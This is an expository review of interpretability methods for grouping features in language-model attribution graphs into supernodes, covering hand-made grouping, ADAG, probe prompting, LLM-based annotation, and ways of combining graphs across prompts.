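They then tried to replace the intermediate step. They built an analogous graph, with a "California" supernode, from a second prompt that had "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones on the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

This swap is better evidence than suppression. Many kinds of damage to a model could stop it from saying "Austin", but few would make it give the capital of California. The result suggests that later parts of the model use the "Texas" group to identify the state, and use another state's features the same way when those replace it. Similar swaps worked with other places, though the features needed a larger boost when the place was not a US state. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that such features may fit less naturally into this circuit.

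Position matters as well as content when grouping nodes, because each node in an attribution graph is a feature at a particular token. In the clearest example from Lindsey and colleagues' paper, the first line of a rhyming couplet ends with "grab it" and Claude ends the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" are active on the line break, before the second line begins. Suppressing them there while activating a "green" feature changed the probability of the final word, but the same intervention at other tokens had no effect. A supernode defined only by meaning would not capture this difference.

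### Public tools for building supernodes

Claude's weights are not public, so outsiders could not repeat these experiments on the same model. The circuit-tracer library from Hanna and colleagues lets them apply the method to open models, and Neuronpedia, a website for inspecting features, offers it in a browser. A user clicks on a node to see its strongest inputs and outputs and the texts that activate it. The user can then label the node, pin it to a smaller graph, and combine it with others into a supernode. The finished graph's URL records these choices, so another researcher can open the graph or extract the groups for steering.

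Hanna and colleagues used these tools to repeat the Dallas experiment on Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google. The address of their graph shows how a hand-made grouping looks in detail. They pinned 26 nodes and sorted 19 of them into five supernodes:

| Supernode | Features | Token position |
|---|---|---|
| capital | 5 | "capital" |
| state | 2 | "state" |
| Texas | 6 | "Dallas" |
| preposition followed by place name | 2 | "is" |
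| capital cities / say a capital city | 4 | "is" |

The other seven nodes are three input tokens, the output token and three ungrouped features. The grouping reduces the 26 nodes to 12 units. The six "Texas" features come from layers 4 to 20, so merging them hides a lot of repetition across layers.

One of the six features, from layer 20, is also active on the last word of the prompt, "is". Hanna and colleagues pinned the feature's node at that position but left it out of the "Texas" supernode. But in their graph for a Spanish prompt about Michael Jordan, they put one feature's nodes at two positions into the same "play" supernode. There may be good reasons for both decisions, but someone who knew only the general criteria could not have predicted them.

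A test of the "Texas" group multiplied its activations by −4 and raised the California features to 10 times their original value, only in layers 16 to 21. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%. The change is large, but the scaling factors were also large, and tokens other than "Sacramento" still had 70% of the probability.

Users can also steer a supernode while the model writes a longer text. For the Spanish prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al", Hanna and colleagues grouped 13 features as "Spanish / non-English text" and held them at −2 times their original value. This changed the model's continuation from "baloncesto en la NBA" to "basket for the Boston Celtics". The model switched to English but stayed on basketball, which fits a graph with separate groups for the language and the sport.

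Since August 2025, users have been able to steer whole supernodes on Neuronpedia without writing code. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) demonstrates this on the Dallas prompt. Suppressing the "capital" group made the model answer "Texas". Suppressing the "Texas" group made it answer "Albany", the capital of New York, so the model was still producing a capital but no longer had the information about which state. Lin calls such results strong evidence for the proposed circuit, though not proof.

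### Time and judgment

Making a graph takes a few clicks, but Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) estimate in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* that fully annotating one takes a researcher one to two hours. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) cites a similar figure of about two hours per prompt for an experienced person. Lindsey and colleagues from five organisations reported in August 2025 that users had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia. At one to two hours each, annotating them all would take one person between three and a half and seven years of full-time work.

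Most features in a graph stay ungrouped even after this effort. Patel and colleagues examined 15 graphs that people had annotated for the circuit-tracer library. On average, a graph had 6.6 supernodes with 4.9 features each, or about 34 grouped features. At the pruning level used in their comparison, a graph had roughly 585 features, so the supernodes covered about 6% of them.

Making a supernode graph by hand therefore involves leaving features out as well as merging them. Ameisen and colleagues leave out parts that they consider necessary but boring, such as features that only indicate that the prompt is a maths problem. They chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour the remaining diagram explains, so it is hard to judge how much was lost.

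Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features by their output vectors and by their edges in the graph, which would be faster and more consistent than grouping by hand, but no automated method produced the full range of groups they needed. This is unsurprising, because a clustering algorithm needs one definition of similarity, but the researchers change theirs from one group to the next. For example, they put the "synergy" feature in the Michael Jordan group because of what happened on one prompt, and its output vector need not resemble those of the other features in the group. Other researchers have since built automated pipelines, some of which use a language model to judge which features belong together.

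Ameisen and colleagues call their process "inherently somewhat subjective". They did not measure how coherent their supernodes are and left readers to check the groups in the published graphs. They also did not report having two people group the same graph independently, which would have shown how much the grouping depends on who does it. Lindsey and colleagues describe their diagrams as "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications". They estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter.

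Errors in the labels can carry over into the groups. Arithmetic features are unusually easy to check, because a researcher can test them on every pair of two-digit numbers. Ameisen and colleagues did this and found that they had made numerous mistakes when they relied on example texts alone. For instance, they had mistaken a feature that responds to adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 for one that represents any sum ending in 5, which many other pairs of numbers can also produce.

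There is no such complete check for ordinary language. Ameisen and colleagues think labels such as "unknown entity" or "harmful request" probably lump together features with specialised roles at different depths of the model. A supernode with a label like that can pass a steering test and still hide several steps of the computation.

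## Can the grouping of features be automated?

Grouping features by hand takes an hour or more per graph, and the clustering methods that Ameisen and colleagues tried did not produce the groups they needed. Three newer pipelines group features with little human input, and they differ mainly in what they compare. ADAG compares units by their causes and effects. Probe prompting compares a feature's responses to several related prompts. The third pipeline, by Patel and colleagues, uses a language model to sort features into groups based on written descriptions of them.

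### Grouping by causes and effects

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, work with circuits of MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They think the usual evidence for labelling a neuron (its example texts and the tokens it promotes) is too local. Example texts show the word on which the neuron fires, but the cause may lie much earlier in the text. In their sample of 128 neurons per layer, the eight preceding tokens explained the firing well only in the first three layers.

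ADAG therefore computes an attribution profile for every neuron on every prompt. The profile consists of two lists of numbers:

input attribution of token i = x(i) · ∂f/∂x(i)

output contribution to logit j = f × ∂L(j)/∂f

Here f is the neuron's activation, x(i) is the vector for input token i, and L(j) is the logit of candidate next token j. The first list shows how much of the activation comes from each word of the prompt. The second shows how much the neuron raises or lowers the logit of each of the five most likely next tokens.

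To compare two neurons, ADAG takes the cosine similarity of their input lists and of their output lists. Cosine similarity is 1 for lists that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Negative values count as 0. Call the results a and c. The similarity of the two neurons is the harmonic mean of a and c, averaged over all prompts on which both neurons appear in the circuit:

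S = average of 2ac / (a + c).

The harmonic mean is high only if both numbers are high. Suppose two neurons both respond to "Dallas", with an input similarity of 0.9, but one raises "Austin" and the other lowers it, with an output similarity of −0.3. A plain average would give 0.3, enough to favor grouping them. In the formula, c and S both become 0, which keeps neurons with opposite effects out of the same group. If the output similarity were 0.1 instead, the plain average would be 0.5 and the harmonic mean 0.18.

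The next step is spectral clustering. It treats the neurons as points in a network whose links have the strengths S, and looks for a division that cuts few strong links. In detail, it forms the matrix

L = I − D^(−1/2) S D^(−1/2),

where D is a diagonal matrix holding each neuron's total similarity to all the others. The eigenvectors of L with the k smallest eigenvalues give every neuron k coordinates, and neurons with strong links between them end up close together. A standard algorithm, k-means, then sorts the points into k clusters around k centres. The researchers choose k themselves: 64 for questions about state capitals and 256 for addition.

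Finally, language models write the labels. For each cluster, ADAG averages the profiles of its neurons. One model proposes a description, and another predicts the profile from that description alone. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and true values. ADAG keeps the best description of the inputs and the best description of the outputs, and Claude Opus 4.6 condenses the two into a short label.

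### How good are ADAG's clusters and labels?

Arora and colleagues compared their clustering with simpler methods that join the two lists end to end and cluster the result, including k-means and Ward's method. Ward's method starts with single neurons and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger increases the spread least. The table gives the results for 64 clusters on the capitals questions. Size variation is the standard deviation of cluster sizes divided by their mean. The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1 and is high if neurons resemble their own cluster more than the nearest other one.

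| Method | Size variation | Silhouette score | Pairs in a cluster with fully opposite effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAG | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.0% |
| ADAG with a plain average | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.5% |
| k-means | 4.16 | 0.02 | 10.3% |
| Ward | 5.18 | −0.05 | 12.4% |

The simple methods put a large share of the neurons into a few huge clusters, which would be useless to a reader. ADAG avoids this, but the other two columns are weaker evidence because the silhouette score uses the same profiles that ADAG clusters, and the formula for S was designed to separate neurons with opposite effects. Another variant reached a higher silhouette score, 0.27, but its clusters were much more uneven. None of these measures shows whether a person would have formed the same groups.

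For the Dallas prompt, the team used eight hand-made supernodes from their earlier paper to test the labels, not the clustering. An expert and the labelling models each described the eight groups from the same information. On the input side, the expert's descriptions scored 0.779 on average and the models' scored 0.774. On the output side, the models did clearly better, scoring 0.812 against the expert's 0.648. But each of the models' descriptions was the best of 20 attempts, chosen by the same measure used in the comparison.

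The labels are not very stable either. The tables in *ADAG* label one cluster both "Oklahoma Tulsa" and "Ohio Oklahoma". A suppressive cluster is "not[factual city answers]" in one place and "not[Phoenix Arizona]" in another, so a reader would take each cluster for two different groups.

Ablation tests whether a cluster affects the model's answer. Llama normally answers the Dallas question with "Austin" at 96.5% probability. Setting the cluster "capital city first token" to zero made it answer "Texas" at 93.4%. Setting "Dallas Texas" to zero lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Removing a cluster that suppresses southern capitals raised "Austin" slightly, to 98.4%. These effects fit the labels, and nobody had to read individual neurons. However, 22 of the 25 clusters in the table for this prompt left "Austin" between 94% and 98.4% when ablated. Many of these have labels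 about other states, such as "Hawaii Hilo".

The same clusters cover other prompts in the dataset, but ablating them gave mixed results. When the correct answer was "Sacramento", ablating "capital city first token" again made the model name the state instead of the capital. But ablating "Los Angeles California" left "Sacramento" at 89.1%, a much smaller effect than ablating its counterpart, "Dallas Texas".

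The name "Dallas Texas" also suggests a problem with attribution profiles. Dallas and Texas are separate steps in the hand-made graph, but their neurons can have similar profiles because, on this prompt, the word "Dallas" activates both kinds of neuron and both raise the score for "Austin". ADAG traces each neuron back to the prompt and forward to the answer, but its similarity measure doesn't include which neurons activate which others. It may therefore merge steps in a chain like the one that made the Dallas graph interesting.

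The results were simpler in a rerun on the larger Qwen3 32B. Only two of the 16 listed clusters had a large effect, and ablating either one cut "Austin" from nearly 100% to below 3%. One of the two was a general group for capitals, so its label, "Sacramento S-capitals", was too narrow.

Addition was harder. The researchers traced all 10,000 sums of two-digit numbers, which took about six hours on four GPUs, and examined 18 + 24 closely. Some clusters had a clear pattern, such as activating when the sum is even. But zeroing or doubling any single cluster never changed the model's top answer, 42, or lowered its probability below 70%. Ablating the cluster "sums near 42" left the probability of 42 at 93.8%. The model probably adds with many overlapping rules of thumb, so no single cluster is essential. In a separate experiment, steering some clusters changed how often Llama gave harmful medical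 advice.

### Grouping by responses to related prompts

A feature that fires on "is" in the Dallas prompt could be detecting the word "is" or preparing the next word, and a single prompt cannot show which. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026; first version November 2025) uses several prompts to tell the two apart.

A language model reads the original prompt, lists its main concepts and writes four or five probe prompts with a similar structure, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". The pipeline runs Gemma-2 2B on these prompts and records where each transcoder feature is most active. It summarises each feature's record as an activation signature, which covers how often the feature peaks on the same word, how many different words it peaks on, whether these are content words or function words such as "is" and "the", and how widely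 its activity spreads over the text.

One feature from the Dallas graph peaks on "is", "the" and "as" in different probes. The only thing these positions have in common is that "capital" comes soon after, so the pipeline names the feature "Say (capital)". It finds such names by searching up to seven tokens to either side of the function word for a content word.

Fixed rules then assign every feature to a role. The pipeline checks them in the order of the table, and the first match decides.

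| Role | Main condition | Typical name |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | Peaks on one content word in at least 80% of the probes | "Texas" |
| Say-X | Peaks on function words, in layer 7 or later | "Say (Austin)" |
| Relationship | Activity spread over much of the text | "(capital) related" |
| Concept | Peaks on several related content words, or lies in an early layer | "Hopper" |

Features with the same role and name form a supernode. The pipeline leaves out features whose role or name varies too much between probes. A researcher who disagrees with a grouping can see which threshold caused it and change that threshold, which is harder with ADAG's eigenvectors.

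Birardi and Paulo set the thresholds by trial on a few circuits. Changing any of the main thresholds by 10% changed the role of at most 1.5% of features, so few features are very close to a boundary. But the number of roles is partly a matter of convenience. Clustering about 8,000 signatures suggested between 8 and 13 natural groups, and the features in the dictionary role fell into two distinct sets.

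On the Dallas prompt, the pipeline put 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes. The graph with only these features had a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. A hand-made graph on Neuronpedia, with 21 features in five supernodes, scored 0.70 and 0.30. The automatic graph therefore accounts for more of the computation, but it uses almost 22 times as many features. Both scores depend only on which features a graph keeps, so shuffling the 458 features into eight random groups would not change them.

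### Testing groups by swapping entities

The entity-swap test does depend on the groups. It extends the experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues replaced "Texas" features with "California" ones. Birardi and Paulo built supernodes for a source prompt and a target prompt, such as one about Fort Wayne and one about a city in Minnesota. They ran the source prompt, multiplied the source features by −2 and amplified the target features by 20. The swap counts as a "hit" if the model gives the target's answer. They let attention patterns change, so the graph's assumptions did not force the result.

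The test used four kinds of two-step question: the capital of the state that contains a city, the author of the book that features a character, the founder of the company that makes a product, and the first name of the artist who made a painting. Each question gives three kinds of supernode, one for the thing named in the prompt, one for the intermediate step and one for the answer.

One control drew random features from outside the relevant supernodes, with the same number in each layer. The other took the most influential features in the graph until their total influence matched that of the supernodes.

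| Domain | Pairs | All three kinds, standard strength | Best setting for each pair | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US states | 2,450 | 31.4% | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Books | 90 | 6.7% | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Products | 132 | 23.5% | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Paintings | 90 | 4.4% | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The researchers got the headline figure of 72.8% by searching for the best setting for each pair. They tried all seven combinations of the three kinds of supernode and looked for a better strength if the standard one failed. With default settings, the rate for US states was 31.4%. The best single combination, state and capital without the city, reached 43.6% at the standard strength. The 72.8% is therefore the share of pairs for which at least one of the settings tried worked, and it doesn't measure how often a setting chosen in advance would work.

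The controls were also given a search, but a narrower one. It covered three samples and a range of strengths for random features, and only strengths for the most influential features. Neither control allowed a search over seven combinations. A second table also gives random features a 4.6% hit rate on US states before the search, which is hard to reconcile with 0.7% after it. Even so, the supernodes at their best settings did much better than the controls on states and books. The evidence on paintings is weak, because the difference between the supernodes and the most influential features on the 56 pairs compared directly could easily be due to chance.

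The definition of a hit is also generous. A continuation counts if one of the answer's longer words appears anywhere in it, or if the first piece of text the model writes is part of the answer. One swap from Seurat to Monet counted even though the probability of "Claude" peaked at about 6% and "Georges" remained the most likely option.

Failed swaps can reveal poor labels. In one swap with Kansas as the target, the model wrote "Kansas is Hutchinson", naming another city in the state instead of the capital, Topeka. The "Kansas" supernode seems to have contained features for Kansas cities in general. A swap from Windows to Oculus steered the model towards the product name "Rift" instead of the founder, apparently because the "company" features represented the product. Suppressing these groups would not have shown the mismatch between their labels and their features.

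Random features removed the original answer in 83.4% of state pairs, nearly as often as the supernodes did (92.8%). In the other three domains, random features removed it more often than the supernodes did. These results are a strong reason to distrust suppression as a test of a label.

### Automatic and hand-made groups on the same test

Only the Dallas graph had a hand-made version, so Birardi and Paulo made Texas the target and tried every other state as the source. The automatic supernodes redirected the answer to "Austin" for 40 of the 49 states, and the hand-made ones for 38. When the researchers shuffled the labels of the hand-made features, none of the 49 swaps worked.

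Although the two kinds of group tied, the hand-made ones amplified fewer features, an average of 4 per attempt compared with 96.5 for the automatic ones, and usually needed a lower strength. In both conditions, the features to suppress in the source state came from the automatic pipeline. The result therefore compares the groups for one state and is little evidence of how people and the pipeline would compare on others.

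In an earlier run of this experiment, the 200 most influential Dallas features kept their automatic labels, so the search could leave out the city features or the state features. Steering these features succeeded for 82% of the states, the same share as the automatic supernodes. When the researchers removed the labels and steered all 200 together, they succeeded for 2%. Knowing which features to leave out helped far more than using any particular ranking to choose features. This is evidence that the labels are useful, but it also means that part of the supernodes' advantage over unlabelled features comes from giving the search more attempts.

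### Grouping by written descriptions

Patel and colleagues asked for the simplest method that gives useful graphs. Their pipeline computes no similarity at all. GPT-5 mini sees five texts that activate a feature, along with the tokens the feature promotes and suppresses, and writes a description of a few words. It then groups the descriptions:

1. It reads the descriptions of the 50 most influential features and proposes supernodes.
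2. It goes through the remaining features in batches of 50 and assigns each to a supernode or leaves it out. It can add a new group, but the instructions tell it to do so rarely.
3. It reviews the result, merges groups that mean the same thing in this prompt, moves misplaced features and drops irrelevant groups.

This pipeline gives the model long instructions where the others use formulas and thresholds. The model must separate features for a concept, features that promote the word for it, and suppressing features, and it must ignore grammar unless the prompt is about grammar. The level of detail should depend on the prompt. For the Dallas question, several neighbouring states might share one group while Texas keeps its own.

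Annotating a graph automatically costs about 5 cents if it has 40 to 80 features and 60 cents if it has about 585. At those prices, annotating the 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia would cost between $350 and $4,200, while doing it by hand would take years.

Patel and colleagues used two tests to compare the groups with those in 15 hand-annotated graphs. In both, a language model is given a short description of a supernode. In feature detection, it has to pick which one of ten described features belongs to the supernode. In text detection, it has to pick which five of ten texts activate the supernode.

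| Groups | Feature detection | Text detection |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Pipeline, 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Pipeline, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |

The feature test favours the pipeline, which builds its groups from the same kind of descriptions that the test uses. A person may have put a feature in a group because of its position or edges, which lowers the group's score on this test. On text detection, the hand-made and pipeline groups score almost the same. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, the hand-made groups scored 72.0% and the pipeline's scored 70.9%.

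A more demanding test used 100 questions about capitals, half with a US state as the middle step and half with a country. The pipeline found a supernode for the middle step in 97 of them. In two of the other three graphs, it missed the right features, and in the third they were absent. Doubling the activations of these supernodes made the correct answer more probable, and suppressing them made it less probable, including on questions the model had got wrong. The earlier results with random features show that the effect of suppression is weak evidence for the labels. The effect of doubling is better evidence, though the test didn't check whether doubling other features would have done the same.

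Automated annotation also makes it possible to search many graphs for interesting circuits. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 extracts from Wikipedia and had another model, GPT-5.4, rate them. They read the ten most promising and found two worth reporting. In one, the model under study continued the text "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and the graph contained groups about rivers although the text mentions no water. The model went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River", so it may have planned to mention the river. The researchers did not test this by steering those groups.

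### High scores for uninformative groups

A test on addition showed a weakness in the scores. Lindsey and colleagues had found that a language model can add numbers along two parallel paths, one for the exact last digit and one for the approximate size of the sum. Patel and colleagues ran their pipeline on about 200 additions, which produced 1,885 supernodes, and had a language model classify the supernodes' names. Only 12 names described a step in the calculation. Most of the rest described a symbol in the prompt, such as "plus sign", or a number for the model to write.

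These groups still scored 87% on feature detection and 70% on text detection, because a group of plus-sign features is easy to recognise. The scores measure whether the members share something that a short description can express, so a group can score well even if it doesn't help explain how the model adds.

The descriptions probably lose the relevant information at the start, because five example texts full of numbers are unlikely to reveal a rule such as "sums ending in 5". ADAG, which used all 10,000 sums, did find clusters with recognisable patterns, although no single cluster controlled the answer.

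Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, report a similar gap for ordinary language. They examined features whose example texts suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer", for passages in which a model says it is only an AI. Steering these features further made Qwen3 1.7B write in a contemplative voice and Gemma-2 2B write as "we". The example texts showed when the features are active, but not everything they do. A pipeline that sorts features by such labels will therefore group them by what activates them.

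The same study shows why steering one feature at a time can miss a group. Suppressing any one of three features left the model's answers to unrelated tasks intact, but suppressing all three at the same strength reduced the answers to placeholder text. The three features' vectors were almost at right angles to each other, so a method that groups features with similar vectors would not have put them together.

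### What counts as similar

The pipelines would sort some features differently because they use different evidence. For example, ADAG may merge a Dallas feature and a Texas feature, since both trace back to "Dallas" and both raise "Austin". Probe prompting separates them if one peaks on "Dallas" and the other on "Texas", and a language model will usually give them different descriptions.

Two features can fire on the same word while one promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it. ADAG separates them. Probe prompting uses only activations, so it can give both the same role and name. The pipeline of Patel and colleagues separates them if the description mentions the tokens each feature suppresses.

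Polysemantic features, such as the "synergy" feature in the hand-made Michael Jordan group, are a third case. That feature's description would probably mention synergy, so a language model might leave it out of the group. ADAG and probe prompting could both include it, because they measure how features behave on the prompts under study rather than on a general collection of texts.

People use the edges between features to decide which belong together, but none of the three does. Patel and colleagues also leave out each feature's layer and position. They list this among the limits of their method, along with the human habit of working backwards from the answer.

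The choice of unit also matters, because neurons seem to be harder to sort by description than transcoder features. When Patel and colleagues reran their pipeline on MLP neurons for the 100 capitals questions, it grouped only 21.6% of them, compared with 60.2% of transcoder features. For the question about the capital of the state containing Burlington, the neuron graph had no Vermont group.

*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) links sparse-autoencoder features in neighbouring layers of Gemma-2 2B if their activations rise and fall together over the tokens of a prompt. It drops features that are active on more than 1% of tokens, because these tend to be generic, and treats each remaining connected set as a group. For most of the facts in the study, only a few groups had a significant effect when steered, so features can be active together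 without contributing to the answer.

*Circuit Insights* (2025) clusters the texts that activate a single feature, rather than the features themselves. These texts may seem to have nothing in common, so its method, CircuitLens, groups them by the circuits that activate the feature and describes each cluster separately. For one feature in layer 12, this revealed patterns that the activations alone did not show. Such descriptions could give a model better information for grouping features, though they would take more work to produce.

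The more recent *Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) groups features by comparing attribution graphs from before and after an edit to the model's weights that changes its answer to one factual question. Features whose role changes form a group related to that fact. Some of them detect the old or new answer, and others concern its history or geography. The researchers used patching to test the selected features on up to 24 edits. The method finds only the features for one piece of knowledge and leaves the rest of the graph ungrouped. It also relies on a transcoder trained before the edit, which may describe the edited model less well.

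### What nobody has tested yet

Most of the evidence comes from questions that test two-step factual recall. Birardi and Paulo tested only this type, Patel and colleagues relied mainly on questions about capitals, and ADAG's evidence is also clearest on questions about capitals. Such questions have a known middle step with a name, like "Texas", so a good group is easy to recognise. The results on addition suggest that automatic labels help less when the steps have no everyday name. Longer reasoning, computer code and conversations remain largely untested.

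The models are also small by current standards. Gemma-2 2B has about two billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B about eight billion. Even Qwen3 32B, the largest, is far smaller than the leading models of 2026. Probe prompting also failed on a French prompt because its list of function words was English, and worked only after Birardi and Paulo added French ones.

Each pipeline also depends on some human choices. ADAG needs a number of clusters, probe prompting needs thresholds and a word list, and Patel and colleagues' pipeline needs several pages of instructions about what makes a useful group. Automation makes these choices explicit and applies them the same way to every graph, but different choices would give different supernodes.

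Nobody has compared the three methods on the same graphs. Birardi and Paulo's swap test works with any grouping, but they did not run it on groups from any other automatic method. Patel and colleagues built their neuron graphs with ADAG's code but did not compare their own grouping with ADAG's clusters.

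## How can graphs of single prompts be combined into a circuit that holds across inputs?

An attribution graph explains one answer to one prompt, but a general account of how a model adds two numbers, or produces the word "during", has to cover many prompts. Keeping only what the graphs of many prompts share may leave very little. In the "during" test of Ameisen and colleagues, no feature was active on all twelve prompts. Supernodes group narrow features within one graph, but a "say 'during'" supernode can have different members on the next prompt, which makes it hard to tell whether two graphs show the same mechanism. ADAG averages the similarity of two neurons over prompts, which helps to group neurons but does not produce a combined graph.

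### Union, intersection and majority vote

Suppose three prompts ending in "during" have the following small, invented graphs. "During-A" and "during-B" are narrow features that both promote the word.

| Edge | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| event → during-A | yes | yes | no |
| during-A → output | yes | yes | no |
| event → during-B | no | no | yes |
| during-B → output | no | no | yes |
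| preposition → output | yes | no | yes |
| date → during-A | no | yes | no |

The union keeps all six edges, but it shows two routes side by side although no prompt uses both, and it grows as prompts are added. The intersection keeps only edges found in all three graphs, and here there are none. A majority vote keeps the edges found in at least two graphs: event → during-A, during-A → output and preposition → output. These form a complete route for the first two prompts, but only the preposition edge applies to the third. The result also depends on the sample, since the vote would have kept the during-B route instead if two of the three prompts had used it.

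Merging during-A and during-B before combining the graphs puts the edges event → during and during → output in all three graphs, so even the intersection contains a complete route. But merging is correct only if the two features have the same function. If they respond to different things and the model uses the difference, the combined circuit omits that difference.

### Matching token positions

Graphs of different prompts are also hard to line up, because the fifth token of one prompt may not correspond to the fifth token of another.

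One solution is to ignore positions. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, traced circuits in FLUX.1, a model that generates images. An image there has 1,024 positions, and the graph for a single image feature had a median of 10,356 nodes. They merged all the nodes of a feature i by adding up its effects on the target t:

A(i→t) = Σ_p A(i,p→t),

where p runs over positions. This cut the number of nodes about tenfold and left the total effect unchanged. Each merged node also keeps a record of where its feature fired. But effects with opposite signs can cancel. A feature that adds 100 at one position and subtracts 100 at another gets a total of zero and looks irrelevant.

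In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) measured how much cancellation between positions changes the ranking of connections between heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They ranked the connections by the signed sum of their effects over positions, then by the sum of absolute values, which cannot cancel. The top 1% of connections differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, but by only 3.9% between different samples of the data. Summing can also favour a connection with small effects at many positions over one with a large effect at a single position. The top 1% differed by 17.5% between ranking by the sum of absolute values and ranking by the largest value at any position.

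Friedman and Song face the same problem when they pool results over several phrasings of a fact. For each phrasing, they add up a feature's scores over all positions and divide by the median for that prompt. They drop features that become more active after the edit on some phrasings and less active on others. The remaining scores Φ(p) for m phrasings go into a power mean:

M = ((1/m) × Σ_p Φ(p)^ρ)^(1/ρ).

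The exponent ρ determines whether the combined score favours features that recur across phrasings or features that score high on a few. For example, a feature that scores 1 on each of four phrasings has the same ordinary average as one that scores 4 on one phrasing and 0 on the rest. With ρ = 1/2, which Friedman and Song call BREADTH, the first gets 1 and the second gets 0.25. With ρ = 2, which they call PEAK, the first still gets 1 but the second gets 2. BREADTH is a softer version of the intersection, and PEAK is closer to the union. Friedman and Song released this tool without testing it.

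Haklay and colleagues keep the positions and match them by their role in the sentence. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", the word "war" is the subject. Another prompt may have "Black Plague" in its place, which takes more tokens but has the same role. A schema lists such roles in order, and the combined graph has one position for each role. The score of an edge e in the combined graph is

g(e) = (1/N) × Σ_x Σ_e′ g_x(e′),

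where x runs over the N prompts and e′ over the edges of prompt x that connect the same components between the same two roles. Scores can still cancel within a role that covers several tokens, but no longer across the whole sentence.

In their first test, GPT-2 small had to complete a year in prompts that all had the same length. Circuits that distinguished positions had orders of magnitude fewer edges than circuits that didn't, and were about as faithful. Across two models and three tasks, circuits built from schemas also gave a better trade-off between size and faithfulness. A language model can write and apply the schemas, and the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those from human schemas. The method requires prompts with a shared structure, so it would be hard to write one schema for twelve unrelated sentences that happen to continue with "during".

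### Weights that need no prompt

Another approach is to read the connections between features directly from the weights. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, pointed out that transcoders make this possible, because one feature's direct contribution to another is the first feature's activation multiplied by a number that is the same for every input. So if a feature's main source fires on a new text, the feature will probably fire too, unless something else suppresses it.

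For cross-layer transcoders, Ameisen and colleagues call this number the virtual weight:

V(s→t) = (sum of the output vectors of s for the layers before t) · (input weights of t).

The dot denotes the dot product, which combines two vectors into a single number. V is the part of the edge weight w(s→t) that doesn't pass through attention heads.

Virtual weights have a serious problem called interference. Millions of features share one residual stream, so nearly every pair has some weight between them, even pairs that never fire together. A large weight between two features that never fire together has no effect on what the model does. In the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest virtual weights of a feature that promotes names of games, and many of them connected it to features with no clear relation to games.

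To remove the interference, they multiply each weight by a measure of how strongly the two features fire together. They call the result target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

TWERA(s→t) = V(s→t) × E[a(s) × a(t)] / E[a(t)],

where a is a feature's activation and E is the average over many tokens. The fraction is the average activation of the source, with more weight on tokens where the target is more active. Suppose the target fires on two tokens out of ten, with activations 1 and 3, and the source is silent on the first of these and has activation 2 on the second. The fraction is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, so a virtual weight of 0.2 becomes 0.3. Another source with a virtual weight of 5 that never fires together with the target gets 0.

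With this correction, many more of the game feature's strongest connections made sense. A second feature for naming games and one for ultimate frisbee stayed near the top, while many unrelated features dropped out. But many connections with tiny virtual weights also rose to the top because their features often fire together, so the ranking reflects co-occurrence as well as the model's weights.

TWERA also fails on inhibition. If a source with a virtual weight of −5 silences the target whenever the source fires, the two are never active together. TWERA is then 0, the same as for interference, even though the source controls when the target can fire. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for familiar names suppress features for "can't answer", which helps determine whether the model answers a question.

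### Two-digit addition

Global weights worked best on addition. Ameisen and colleagues began with the graph for a single prompt, "calc: 36+59=", in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For each feature active on the equals sign, they plotted its activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

The graph has three main paths. One computes the last digit. In this path, features for numbers ending in 6 and numbers ending in 9 activate a "_6 + _9" feature, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The other two paths estimate the sum at roughly 92, with different precision. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

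The "_6 + _9" feature is one of what Ameisen and colleagues call lookup table features, which detect particular pairs of numbers. The model needs this intermediate step because a feature can't detect a sum directly from the two numbers. Such a feature would add one contribution from each number and fire if the total was positive. If it fired on 1+4 and 2+3 to detect "sum = 5", the four contributions together would be positive. The same four contributions make up the inputs for 1+3 and 2+4, so the feature would also fire on at least one of those wrong sums.

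To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of each group's activations. Suppressing the last-digit features of either number shut down the whole last-digit path but left the size estimate mostly intact. With the features for 6 suppressed, the model answered 98, which is about the right size and ends in the last digit of 9 + 9. With the features for 9 suppressed, it answered 91, although the last digit of 6 + 6 would predict 92. Suppressing the "_6 + _9" features spread the answer over a range of about 5.

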